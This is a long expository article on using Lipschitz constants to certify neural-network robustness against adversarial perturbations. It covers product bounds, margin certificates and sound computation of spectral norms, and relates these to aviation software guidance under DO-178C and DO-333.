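# Lipschitz bounds, formal proof and the limits of certifying neural networks under DO-333

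## Neural networks, small perturbations and the approval of aircraft software

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from examples. Trained networks often work well, but a change to the input too small for a person to see can change the output completely. Anyone who wants to use such a network in an aircraft needs evidence that this will not happen where it matters, and a mathematical proof would be very strong evidence. For some networks, such a proof takes little computation. It uses a Lipschitz constant, a number that limits how far the output can move when the input moves by a given distance. DO-178C, which developers of airborne software follow, and its 2011 supplement on formal methods, DO-333, already give guidance on when a proof may count as evidence about software. How far a proof about a neural network can satisfy that guidance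 depends on exact definitions, starting with the definition of the network.

### The network as a fixed function

The simplest networks are feed-forward: numbers go in at one end, pass through a series of layers and come out at the other end, with no loops. Each layer multiplies the list of numbers it receives by a matrix of weights and adds a list of constants, the biases. Every layer except the last then replaces negative results with zero. This step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and without it the layers would collapse into a single matrix multiplication plus a constant. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, write the recipe as

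$$\hat{x}_{i+1} = W_{i+1}x_i + b_{i+1}, \qquad x_i = \max\{0, \hat{x}_i\}$$

where $x_0$ is the input, $W$ and $b$ are a layer's weights and biases, and the second equation applies only to the layers between input and output. The last layer produces scores, one for each class the network can choose, and the decision is the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the chosen class minus the score of a competitor.

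Here is a network small enough to compute by hand. It has two inputs, $p$ and $q$, and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 2p - q), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ p + q - 1)$$

The score for class A is $h_1 - h_2$ and the score for class B is $3h_2 - h_1$. At the input $(0.6, 0.5)$, the hidden units are 0.7 and 0.1, so the scores are 0.6 and −0.4, and the network classifies the input as A with a margin of 1. Image classifiers work the same way with thousands or millions of weights.

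During training, a procedure repeatedly compares the network's outputs with known answers and adjusts the weights. Urban and Miné call this phase highly non-deterministic, which conflicts with the predictability and traceability that safety-critical software development requires. During inference the weights are fixed, and the network is an ordinary function, if we ignore rounding for now. Most of the formal methods that Urban and Miné survey apply to the network after training, and they can work because there is then a definite function to prove things about. However, a proof covers only one set of weights, so it does not carry over to a retrained network.

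### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. Given an image $x$ and a wrong class, they looked for the smallest change $r$, in Euclidean length, such that the network assigns $x + r$ to the wrong class while every pixel stays in its legal range. Solving this exactly is hard in general, so they approximated the answer with a standard numerical optimiser. For every network and sample they tried, they found an altered image that the network misclassified but that was hard to tell from the original by eye. In one set of pictures, the network classified every altered image as "ostrich".

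The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) illustrates the effect with a panda that becomes a wombat after a barely visible amount of noise is added. The cause has been debated. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) rejected the early explanations of excessive nonlinearity and overfitting, and argued that the main cause is the networks' linearity. In a weighted sum of several hundred pixels, changing each pixel by 0.01 in the direction that increases the sum makes the small contributions add up, whereas changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel. The phenomenon persists, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent theoretical treatment.

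Adversarial examples computed against one network can also fool another trained on different data, so an attacker may not need access to the network under attack. Szegedy and colleagues split MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained networks on each. Perturbations they computed against a network trained on one half fooled a network trained on the other half for only 5.9% of images, but this rose to 43% when they enlarged the perturbations by about 40%.

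### What robustness at one input means

Defining a "small change" precisely requires a measure of distance. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the coordinates. The maximum norm (also $L_\infty$, or Chebyshev distance) is the largest change to any single coordinate. The perturbation ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around an input is the set of all inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of it. In high dimensions, this set depends heavily on the choice of norm, so a radius is meaningful only if the norm is stated. For example, an MNIST image has 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 coordinates. If every pixel changes by 0.1, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the image moves by 0.1 in the maximum norm and by $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$ in the Euclidean norm.

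Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, give the definition in its usual form. A network $N$ is robust at the input $v$, for the radius $\varepsilon$, if

$$\forall u:\ \|v - u\| \le \varepsilon \implies \mathrm{ArgMax}(N(v)) = \mathrm{ArgMax}(N(u))$$

with the Euclidean norm in their case. ArgMax picks out the class with the highest score. In words: every input in the ball gets the same decision as the input at its centre.

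In the toy network, for example, the margin of A over B is $4 - 6q$ close to $(0.6, 0.5)$, wherever both hidden units are positive. This margin does not depend on $p$ and reaches zero at $q = 2/3$. (Where $h_2$ is zero, the margin is $2h_1$, which stays positive this close to the input.) So the network is robust at that input for every radius below $1/6$ in either of the two norms.

The definition applies to one input at a time. Tobler and colleagues point out that no useful classifier can be robust everywhere, because a network that gives two different answers has a boundary between them, and inputs right next to that boundary are not robust. The definition also does not require the network's answer to be correct, so a network that classifies a picture of a panda as a wombat throughout the ball is still robust at that picture.

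### Why testing does not settle it

One failing test is enough to refute robustness, but passing tests cannot establish it because there are far too many inputs to check. With 8-bit pixels, each of the 784 pixels has 256 possible values, giving $256^{784}$ possible images, or about $10^{1888}$. Even a single perturbation ball contains too many images to test. If each pixel may go up by one grey level, go down by one, or stay the same, there are $3^{784}$ combinations, about $10^{374}$ (somewhat fewer if some pixels are already fully black or white). A computer that checked a billion images a second would check about $3 \times 10^{16}$ in a year.

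When engineers cannot test every possible input, they normally test a sample. This works when a random sample is likely to reveal the failures. Szegedy and colleagues found failures in three digit classifiers that testing with random noise alone would have missed. The classifiers made errors on about 2% of unaltered test images. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 per pixel raised this to between 2.2% and 2.6%. Adversarial perturbations of about the same size, computed specifically for the network being tested, raised it to 100%.

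Searching for adversarial examples with an optimiser is a much better test than adding random noise, but the search may find none only because it is too weak. Ruling out failures requires an argument that covers every input in the ball.

### Sound and complete analysis

An analysis is sound if it never declares a property true when it may be false. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by Brown, Delseny and colleagues, uses the word in this sense for aircraft software. An analysis is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that never declares any property true is sound, but it is harder to make a sound analysis that is also useful.

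The toy network can show a sound analysis failing to prove a true property. Take the maximum norm and a radius of 0.1, so that $p$ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and $q$ between 0.4 and 0.6. A simple method computes the range of each hidden unit separately and finds that $h_1$ lies between 0.4 and 1.0 and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.3. The margin is $2h_1 - 4h_2$, so the worst combination gives $0.8 - 1.2 = -0.4$, and the method cannot prove robustness. Yet the network is robust at this radius, with a true smallest margin of 0.4. The worst combination is impossible because the lowest $h_1$ needs $p = 0.5$ and the highest $h_2$ needs $p = 0.7$. At a radius of 0.05, the same calculation gives a worst case of 0.3, which proves robustness. Urban and Miné describe this trade-off for software analysis in general. Methods that track a simple over-approximation of what a program can do are fast and sound, but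 they sometimes raise false alarms.

Complete methods exist for ReLU networks too. Each ReLU either passes its input through or blocks it, so 300 units allow up to $2^{300}$ patterns. The general verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Urban and Miné report that the solver Reluplex typically needed hours, and in one case more than two days, to verify properties of prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, while its successor Marabou completed each of those benchmarks within an hour. These figures date from 2021 or earlier, and the tools may have improved since. Urban and Miné also warn that complete methods are typically sound only for exact real-number arithmetic, which computers do not use.

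An unsound analysis is a greater safety risk than an incomplete one, because it can put a false guarantee into the evidence for an aircraft's approval. An incomplete analysis only fails to prove some properties that are true.

### Two meanings of "certify"

In machine learning, a certifier is a program that issues robustness certificates without any official's involvement. It takes a radius and a network's output at one input, and either issues a certificate or returns none. The certificate is a proof that no input within that radius of the original changes the network's decision.

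In aviation, an authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies an aircraft or a piece of equipment by examining evidence about it and deciding whether to grant an airworthiness approval. The evidence includes plans, requirements, code, tests and the tools that developers used. A robustness certificate could at most be one item of that evidence, and a network that is "certified" in the machine-learning sense may have no official status with the FAA.

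"Robustness" has the same problem. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, quote the aviation definition, which concerns whether software keeps operating correctly despite abnormal inputs or conditions. An adversarial image need not be abnormal in any way a range check would catch, since every pixel has a legal value.

### DO-178C in outline

The standards body RTCA published DO-178C in December 2011, and its European equivalent is ED-12C. DO-178C is guidance that developers use as a means of compliance, a way of showing that their software meets the airworthiness regulations. The FAA accepts it as one such means, but not the only one, in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an advisory circular it lists as active. A developer who chooses DO-178C must follow it in all applicable respects. EASA sets much the same terms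 in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), under which a developer who prefers another route must ensure an equivalent level of software safety and obtain EASA's approval.

The amount of work DO-178C requires depends on the software level, which reflects the worst effect that malfunctioning software could have on the aircraft. *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), describes Level A as the most critical, with the most rigorous objectives, and Level E as having no objectives.

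The objectives cover each stage of development, from system requirements to executable code. Developers first derive high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, from the requirements on the whole system. From these they derive a software architecture and low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from. They then write the source code and compile it into the executable that runs on the aircraft's computer. Moy and Ledinot give "the program is never in a certain error state" as an example of a high-level requirement and "this function computes these outputs from these inputs" as an example of a low-level one. At each step, someone must check that the new item complies with the previous one and that every part of it can be traced to the previous one.

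For the executable, the main check is testing, and the tests come from the requirements. Brown and colleagues, who were describing the previous edition, DO-178B, explain that developers then have to check the tests themselves. They confirm that test cases exist for each requirement, and they measure structural coverage, that is, how much of the code's structure those tests have exercised. Code that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that has no business being there. (For a neural network this measure is less informative than it sounds. The code is mostly loops of multiplication and addition, and a handful of images may exercise nearly all of it.)

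The approach is expensive and has a good safety record. Moy and Ledinot report that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development activities, and that from 1992 to the time of writing nobody had attributed a fatality to software that implemented its requirements wrongly. That claim does not cover software that correctly implemented a bad requirement. Holloway and Graydon similarly note that DO-178C relies on a separate safety process and sound system requirements, while its own objectives provide confidence that the software meets those requirements. A network that learned its behaviour from examples fits awkwardly into this scheme because nobody derived its weights from a requirement.

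RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (DO-333, 2011) adds to, modifies and replaces some of the objectives in those two standards so that developers can use mathematical proof in place of some of the testing.

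## What a Lipschitz constant says about a network

One kind of proof about a neural network starts from a limit on how fast the network's output can change. Let $f$ be a function that turns one list of numbers into another. A number $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of $f$ if

$$\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le L\,\|x - y\| \quad \text{for all inputs } x \text{ and } y.$$

If $L$ satisfies this, so does every larger number. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, follow the usual mathematical convention and reserve the name "the Lipschitz constant" for the smallest such number, which makes every larger one an upper bound. A robustness proof can use any upper bound, but it will miss some certificates if the bound is too large. Using a number below the Lipschitz constant can lead to false certificates.

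A Lipschitz constant is global if the inequality holds for every pair of inputs, and local if it holds only for pairs inside a stated region, such as a perturbation ball. A network with one input and two hidden units shows the difference:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$$

This function is 0 for every negative $x$, rises with slope 1 between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 from there on. Its true global constant is 1. On the interval $[2, 4]$ the output never changes, so the true local constant is 0.

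### Slopes and the choice of norm

For a function of one variable, the true constant is the steepest slope. With many inputs and outputs, the Jacobian takes the place of the slope. It is the matrix of all partial derivatives, with one row per output and one column per input, and close to a given input the function behaves like multiplication by this matrix (plus a constant). In Euclidean distance, the true constant is

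$$L(f) = \sup_x \|J_f(x)\|_2$$

where $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector.

A ReLU network has kinks, where a hidden unit switches on or off and the derivative does not exist. The function $f$ has kinks at 0 and 1. *LipBaB* (2021), a paper on computing the true constant exactly, explains why the formula can skip them. At a kink, the natural replacement for the Jacobian is the set of all weighted averages of nearby Jacobians, and the norm of an average never exceeds the largest norm among the matrices averaged.

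Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, extend the formula to local constants and to any pair of norms. They state it for all open regions, but the region must also be convex, like a ball or an interval. On the region made up of the two intervals $(-2, -1)$ and $(2, 3)$, the slope of $f$ is 0 everywhere, but $f$ is 0 on one interval and 1 on the other, so the true local constant is 1/3. Jordan and Dimakis also warn against trusting the slopes that machine-learning software computes at kinks. The expression $2x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch computes a slope of 2 at zero. They prove that almost all ReLU networks are free of this problem.

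The Lipschitz constant depends on the norm used to measure changes in the input. The toy network with inputs $p$ and $q$ had hidden units $h_1 = \max(0, 2p - q)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, p + q - 1)$, and its margin of class A over class B was $2h_1 - 4h_2$. The margin's gradient is $(0, -6)$ where both units are positive, $(-4, -4)$ where only $h_2$ is positive, and $(4, -2)$ where only $h_1$ is positive. The Euclidean lengths of these gradients are 6, 5.7 and 4.5. In the maximum norm, both inputs can move by the full distance at once, so each gradient is measured by the sum of its absolute values, which gives 6, 8 and 6. The margin's true global constant is therefore 6 in the Euclidean norm and 8 in the maximum norm.

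Converting a certificate from one norm to another can weaken it considerably, since changing every pixel of an MNIST image by $\varepsilon$ moves the image by $28\varepsilon$ in Euclidean distance. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) certify MNIST classifiers at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, which they describe as large. When all the pixels change at once, this certificate covers changes of only up to about 0.056 per pixel, or 14 grey levels out of 255.

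### The product bound

Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even for a ReLU network with a single hidden layer. An upper bound is much easier to compute. As far as they know, the first such bound for a neural network came from Szegedy and colleagues, in the paper that introduced adversarial examples. The derivation follows the distance between two inputs, $u$ and $v$, through the network.

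Each layer first multiplies its input by its weight matrix $W$ and adds its bias $b$. When we subtract the result for input $u$ from the result for input $v$, the bias cancels, leaving $W(v - u)$. By the definition of the spectral norm, this vector is at most $\|W\|_2$ times as long as $v - u$.

Then ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. If the two values in a coordinate are both positive, ReLU leaves their difference unchanged. If both are negative, the difference becomes zero. If one is positive and the other negative, ReLU raises the negative one to zero, which brings the two closer. The difference does not grow in any coordinate, so the Euclidean distance does not grow either.

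The next layer starts from the distance that this layer produced, so the stretching factors multiply. For a network with weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_n$,

$$\|N(v) - N(u)\|_2 \le \|W_n\|_2 \cdots \|W_2\|_2\,\|W_1\|_2 \cdot \|v - u\|_2.$$

The product of the spectral norms is thus a global Lipschitz constant of the network. This holds for any activation function that never increases distance, and Scaman and Virmaux list several besides ReLU, including tanh and the sigmoid. For another norm, *Parseval Networks* (2017) replaces the spectral norm with the largest stretching factor in that norm. The calculation uses one number per layer and no search over inputs, although computing those numbers without underestimating them takes some care.

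For $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$, the hidden layer multiplies $x$ by the column $(1, 1)$, which stretches distances by $\sqrt{2}$. The output layer multiplies the two hidden values by the row $(1, -1)$, whose spectral norm is also $\sqrt{2}$. The product bound is therefore 2, while the true global Lipschitz constant is 1.

### Where the bound is loose

The output row $(1, -1)$ stretches by its full $\sqrt{2}$ only when one hidden value rises and the other falls by the same amount. But the column $(1, 1)$ always moves both values in the same direction before ReLU. When both units are on, their contributions cancel and the slope is 0. When only the first is on, the slope is 1. No input gives a slope of 2, because the bound multiplies each layer's worst case and these two cannot occur together. In general, according to Scaman and Virmaux, the product bound is exact only if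 the direction in which each matrix stretches most, after passing through the activation functions, lines up with the direction to which the next matrix is most sensitive. They note that these directions tend not to line up in practice.

The product bound also does not depend on the biases. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) points out that a bias never changes the Lipschitz constant of its own layer. It can change the true constant of the whole network, though, because biases help determine which units are on for which inputs. If we replace the bias of −1 in $f$ with 0, the two terms cancel everywhere, so the true constant becomes 0, but the product bound is still 2.

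The global constant is 1 but the local constant on $[2, 4]$ is 0, because only the global constant has to allow for the slope between 0 and 1.

The bound obtained by multiplying each layer's worst case gets looser with depth, and according to *Parseval Networks*, the constant can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Scaman and Virmaux measured the effect on networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer, all trained on the same synthetic data. With only two inputs, a grid search over the input space comes close to the true constant.

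| Layers | Product bound | Constant found by grid search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 6.56 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

The networks became only slightly steeper with depth, so nearly all of the growth in the bound is looseness. For AlexNet, an early and influential image classifier, Scaman and Virmaux obtained a product bound of about 36 million. AlexNet has too many inputs for grid search, and they left open how far the bound is from the true constant.

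We can therefore infer little from a large bound. Szegedy and colleagues, who computed bounds for the layers of AlexNet, noted that large bounds do not show that adversarial examples exist, although small enough bounds rule them out.

### The margin certificate

How small is small enough depends on the margin. Suppose a network chooses class $j$ at the input $v$, and let $m_i(v) = N(v)_j - N(v)_i$ be its margin over a competing class $i$. The margin is itself a function of the input, so it has Lipschitz constants of its own. Let $L_{i,j}$ be one of them, a margin Lipschitz constant. For every input $u$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $v$,

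$$m_i(u) \ge m_i(v) - L_{i,j}\,\|v - u\| \ge m_i(v) - L_{i,j}\,\varepsilon.$$

If $m_i(v) > L_{i,j}\,\varepsilon$, the right-hand side is positive, so class $j$ scores higher than class $i$ everywhere in the ball. If the inequality holds for every competing class $i$, no input in the ball changes the decision, which is what a robustness certificate has to prove.

With scores of 4 and 1, for example, the margin is 3. If the margin constant is 6, the certifier can certify every $\varepsilon$ below $3/6 = 0.5$. At exactly 0.5, the inequality still allows a tie, so there is no certificate. A class other than the runner-up can limit the radius. If a third class has a score of 0 and a margin constant of 10, the margin over it is 4, which is larger, but the certified radius falls to $4/10 = 0.4$.

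Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, claim to give the first formal guarantees of this kind. For each input, they give a lower bound on the change needed to alter the decision. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) gives a simpler proof, based on local Lipschitz constants, that also covers ReLU networks and other norms. Once a certifier has global constants, it can check each new input with only a few multiplications and comparisons. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, puts the time at milliseconds per input.

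There are several ways to compute a margin constant from the spectral norms. Tsuzuku and colleagues multiply the constant of the whole network by $\sqrt{2}$, because an output movement of length $d$ changes the margin most, by $\sqrt{2}\,d$, when it lowers the winning score and raises a competing one by equal amounts. Leino and colleagues start from a separate constant for each score and add those of the winning and competing scores. Both groups, as well as Tobler and colleagues, describe some form of a tighter method, which subtracts one score's row of the last weight matrix from the other's and multiplies the length of the difference by the norms of the earlier layers. At the input $(0.6, 0.5)$, where the toy network has a margin of 1, the methods give the following results.

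| Source of the margin constant | Constant | Certified radius (Euclidean) |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{2}$ times the product bound for the network | 11.1 | 0.090 |
| Sum of the constants of the two scores | 10.5 | 0.095 |
| Difference of the two output rows | 10.3 | 0.097 |
| True global constant of the margin | 6 | 0.167 |

The radius in the last row is the exact one, 1/6.

*Lipschitz Bounds and Curvature-Based Verification*, an online guide, leaves the $\sqrt{2}$ out of its formula for the certified radius, which makes the formula unsound. For example, a network with one input $x$ and the scores $x/\sqrt{2}$ and $-x/\sqrt{2}$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its margin at $x = 1$ is about 1.41. Dividing the margin by the constant gives a radius of 1.41, but the decision changes once $x$ falls below 0, which is only a distance of 1 away.

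### Global or local constants

Since a local constant is never larger than the global one, using it can increase the certified radius but never reduce it. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the possible gain for a small digit classifier with ordinary training. The product bound was about 40 times their estimate of the true global constant, which was only 1.13 times the local constant. The smallest adversarial perturbation they found was 1.82 times the radius that the local constant would have certified. These figures are rough because they estimated the true constants from the steepest slopes they could find and the smallest perturbation from an attack. But for that network, the product bound was by far the largest source of looseness. Even the exact local constant would leave a gap, because the certificate assumes that the margin falls at the steepest rate in the ball all the way to the edge.

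Local constants also take more computation, because a certifier has to compute a new one for every input. Leino and colleagues argue that a network can do without them. They prove that if local constants certify some finite set of inputs, then another function gives the same answers on those inputs, and its global constant certifies all of them. With two classes, inputs from different classes that are both robust at radius $\varepsilon$ must be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, since otherwise their balls would share a point that would have to be in both classes. A boundary drawn halfway between the classes is therefore more than $\varepsilon$ away from every input in the set. The function that outputs the distance to this boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Its absolute value at each input in the set exceeds $\varepsilon$, which is what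 the certificate requires.

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* reports the criticism that limiting the Lipschitz constant may restrict a network too much. Leino and colleagues show that, in principle, a function with a limited constant can still classify accurately if the classes are far enough apart. They acknowledge that training may not find such a function, and that the computed bound may be too loose even if it does. Experiments are needed to determine whether networks trained to have small constants stay accurate.

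### Sensitivity, correctness and generalisation

A Lipschitz constant measures sensitivity, and a network can easily have low sensitivity without being accurate. A digit classifier that gives every image a score of 4 for "seven" and 1 for each other digit has a true constant of 0. The margin check certifies this classifier at every radius, even though it misclassifies about nine in ten images. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that their own training method would favour constant functions if the required radius were extremely large.

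The constant alone is also a poor way to compare networks. Dividing all the weights and biases of the last layer by 10 divides both the Lipschitz constant and every margin by 10, so the network's decisions and certified radii don't change. Tobler and colleagues describe Lipschitz bounds as a global metric of a network's robustness, which is reasonable only when comparing networks with margins of similar size.

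A certificate can also apply to a wrong answer. For example, a network may classify a panda as a wombat throughout the ball. Researchers therefore report verified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the certifier certifies. The "seven" classifier would score about 10%. Computing this measure requires the true labels, which are available for a test set but not for the images a network receives in service, so a certificate for one of those images can only show that the decision is stable.

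No useful classifier is robust right next to its decision boundaries, where the margin shrinks to zero. Leino and colleagues therefore let the network abstain by adding an output that is selected whenever the margin check fails. If the check uses radius $\varepsilon/2$, two inputs within $\varepsilon$ of each other can never receive different answers, although one or both may receive none. This is because their midpoint lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of both, so two different certified answers would both have to hold there. Leino and colleagues call this property global robustness, and a network that always abstains also has it.

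Euclidean distance may be the wrong measure of whether an image's meaning has changed. Suppose an image shows the digit 1 as a white vertical stroke, 20 pixels tall, on a black background. Shifting the stroke sideways by one pixel doesn't change its meaning, but 20 pixels turn white and 20 turn black, so the image moves by $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$. This is four times the radius of 1.58 that Leino and colleagues call large. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier observed that pictures of one object from different viewpoints can be far apart in pixel space. A small move can also change an image's meaning. Turning two black pixels white moves an image by only 1.41, which is within the 1.58 radius. If those two pixels close the gap that distinguishes one symbol from another, a certificate at that radius guarantees that the network will give both symbols the same label.

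Generalisation, meaning how well a trained network does on new inputs compared with its training examples, is also a separate matter. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites several theoretical works that connect Lipschitz constants to generalisation, and Jordan and Dimakis cite a result that classifiers with lower constants generalise better. But such results concern the average error over new inputs, usually assumed to come from the same source as the training data, whereas a certificate covers every input in one ball, wherever it comes from. The digit classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues attacked generalised well without being robust. The "seven" classifier also generalises perfectly by this definition, because it is equally inaccurate on new images and training images.

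For the same reason, certifying a whole test set does not certify the next image from the camera. Moving the stroke by one pixel puts the image outside the ball around the original, and a new image will usually be even further away. Each new image needs its own margin check, which takes little computation because the global constants are already available.

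## Computing a sound upper bound

Because the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard to compute, certifiers use upper bounds. These bounds differ in how close they are to the exact constant and how long they take to compute. Some popular methods for estimating the constant do not give an upper bound.

### What the hardness result rules out

The network in the hardness proof of Scaman and Virmaux has one hidden layer of $n$ ReLU units and a single output that adds up their values. At any given input, the gradient of the output is the sum of the weight rows of the units that are on. The rows are linearly independent, so every combination of on and off occurs at some input. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the length of the longest vector we can make by adding up some of the rows. There are $2^n$ selections of rows, and finding the one with the longest sum means maximising a convex quadratic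 function over a hypercube, which is a known NP-hard problem.

Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute the exact Lipschitz constant of every ReLU network in polynomial time. Jordan and Dimakis also prove that, for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation within a certain factor of the true constant, and this factor grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. Their proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP.

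Both results are about the worst case. They rule out a fast method that guarantees a usefully tight bound for every network. An exact answer is still possible for a small network, or for a large one with convenient weights. For example, if all the weights in the network above are non-negative, the longest sum is the sum of all the rows. The product bound also remains a fast and valid upper bound for every network.

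### Power iteration approaches the norm from below

The product bound needs the spectral norm of each weight matrix $W$, and the usual way to compute it is power iteration. The program starts with a random vector, multiplies it by $W$ and then by the transpose $W^\top$, rescales it to length 1, and repeats. Each round turns the vector towards the direction that $W$ stretches most. The estimate is $\|Wv\|_2$, where $v$ is the current unit vector. Since the spectral norm is the largest value of $\|Wv\|_2$ over all unit vectors, power iteration in exact arithmetic never overestimates the norm and usually underestimates it.

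The matrix $\mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, so its spectral norm is 2. If power iteration starts near the second axis, in the direction $(0.01, 1)$, the successive estimates are 1.000, 1.002, 1.037, 1.368, 1.898, 1.993 and 1.9996. A program that stops when the estimate changes by less than 1% would stop at 1.002, about half the true norm. Halving the estimate of one layer's norm doubles every certified radius, so many of the resulting certificates could be false.

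In *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) tested power iteration on 100 random 2,000 × 1,000 matrices. It needed at least 90 iterations to converge fully, and up to 5,000 for some matrices. Its estimate was below the reference value at every step they recorded.

The same thing happens in trained networks. For one convolutional layer of ResNet18, an image classifier, Delattre and colleagues found that an earlier upper bound came out at 2.03, below the reference value of 2.05. The formula was valid, but the program evaluated it with power iteration. The reference value also came from power iteration, with 100 rounds, so the true norm may be higher still. Scaman and Virmaux likewise use power iteration for their layer norms, so their figure of 36 million for AlexNet is strictly an estimate of the product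 bound.

### Gram iteration approaches it from above

A matrix stretches certain perpendicular directions by fixed factors, its singular values, and the largest of these is the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm, $\|W\|_F$, is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the entries. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squares of all the singular values, so it is never smaller than the spectral norm. It is very easy to compute but can be much too large. Gram iteration reduces the excess by squaring the singular values repeatedly, so that the largest one dominates the sum:

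$$G_1 = W, \qquad G_{t+1} = G_t^\top G_t, \qquad \|W\|_2 \le \|G_t\|_F^{\,1/2^{t-1}}.$$

For $\mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$, the successive matrices are $\mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$, $\mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(16, 1)$, which give bounds of $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.236$, $\sqrt[4]{17} \approx 2.031$ and $\sqrt[8]{257} \approx 2.001$. We can stop at any of these and still have a valid upper bound, whereas stopping power iteration early can underestimate the norm.

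We also know in advance that the bound from $G_t$ is at most $r^{1/2^t}$ times the true norm, where $r$ is the number of singular values of $W$. With 1,000 singular values, the Frobenius norm could be about 32 times the true norm, but after ten squarings the bound is at most 0.34% too large. On the random matrices, Gram iteration always converged in fewer than 15 steps.

Each step multiplies two whole matrices, which takes more computation than a round of power iteration. Tobler and colleagues did this in exact fractions. The first layer of their CIFAR-10 classifier (CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs) has 3,072 inputs and 512 units, and it took tens of hours. Murray uses floating-point numbers, adds a proven allowance for rounding, and gets all the norms of the same network in 19.5 seconds on a laptop. Part of the speedup comes from starting the iteration with the 512-by-512 product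 instead of the 3,072-by-3,072 one, which is possible because a matrix and its transpose have the same norm.

A convolutional layer, which slides a small grid of weights across an image, is enormous when written out as a matrix. Delattre and colleagues avoid working with the full matrix by assuming circular padding, where the grid wraps round to the opposite edge of the image. A Fourier transform then splits the matrix into many small ones, and Gram iteration can bound each of them separately. But most networks pad the image with a constant, usually zero, and the circular norm can be smaller than the norm with zero padding, so it is not always an upper bound. For example, if a layer subtracts from each pixel its left neighbour in a row of three pixels, its norm is $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ with circular padding and about 1.80 with zero padding. Adding enough zeros to the image before the circular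 calculation fixes this, because the grid then never wraps round onto a real pixel. With one extra zero in the example, the circular norm is 2, which is a valid bound.

### Small errors multiply

Errors in the layers' norms multiply through the network. The Frobenius norm of $\mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ is 12% too large, but over ten such layers the product is three times too large. With the third Gram bound, 2.001, the product over the same ten layers would be 0.5% too large.

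Real weight matrices have hundreds of singular values, so the effect is much worse. Murray tested two closed-form bounds, the Frobenius norm and a similar formula based on row and column sums. They overestimated the norm of each hidden layer by a factor of 4 to 16, which inflated the product by a factor of $10^4$ to $10^{10}$ and would have left no certificates. For ResNet152, a much deeper relative of ResNet18, Delattre and colleagues found that one fast closed-form method gave a product about $10^{96}$ times their reference value. Gram iteration gave 1.9 times the reference, as did an exact calculation for circular padding, so the factor of 1.9 comes from the padding.

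The product bound is loose even when each layer's norm is computed exactly. Scaman and Virmaux estimate this looseness in an idealised case, where each matrix stretches one direction far more than any other and these directions are random. Each layer of activation functions then makes the bound too large by a factor of about $\pi$. A network with five weight matrices has four such layers, so its bound is about 100 times too large. To reduce this error, their SeqLip method takes each pair of neighbouring matrices together and searches for the pattern of on and off units that gives the largest norm.

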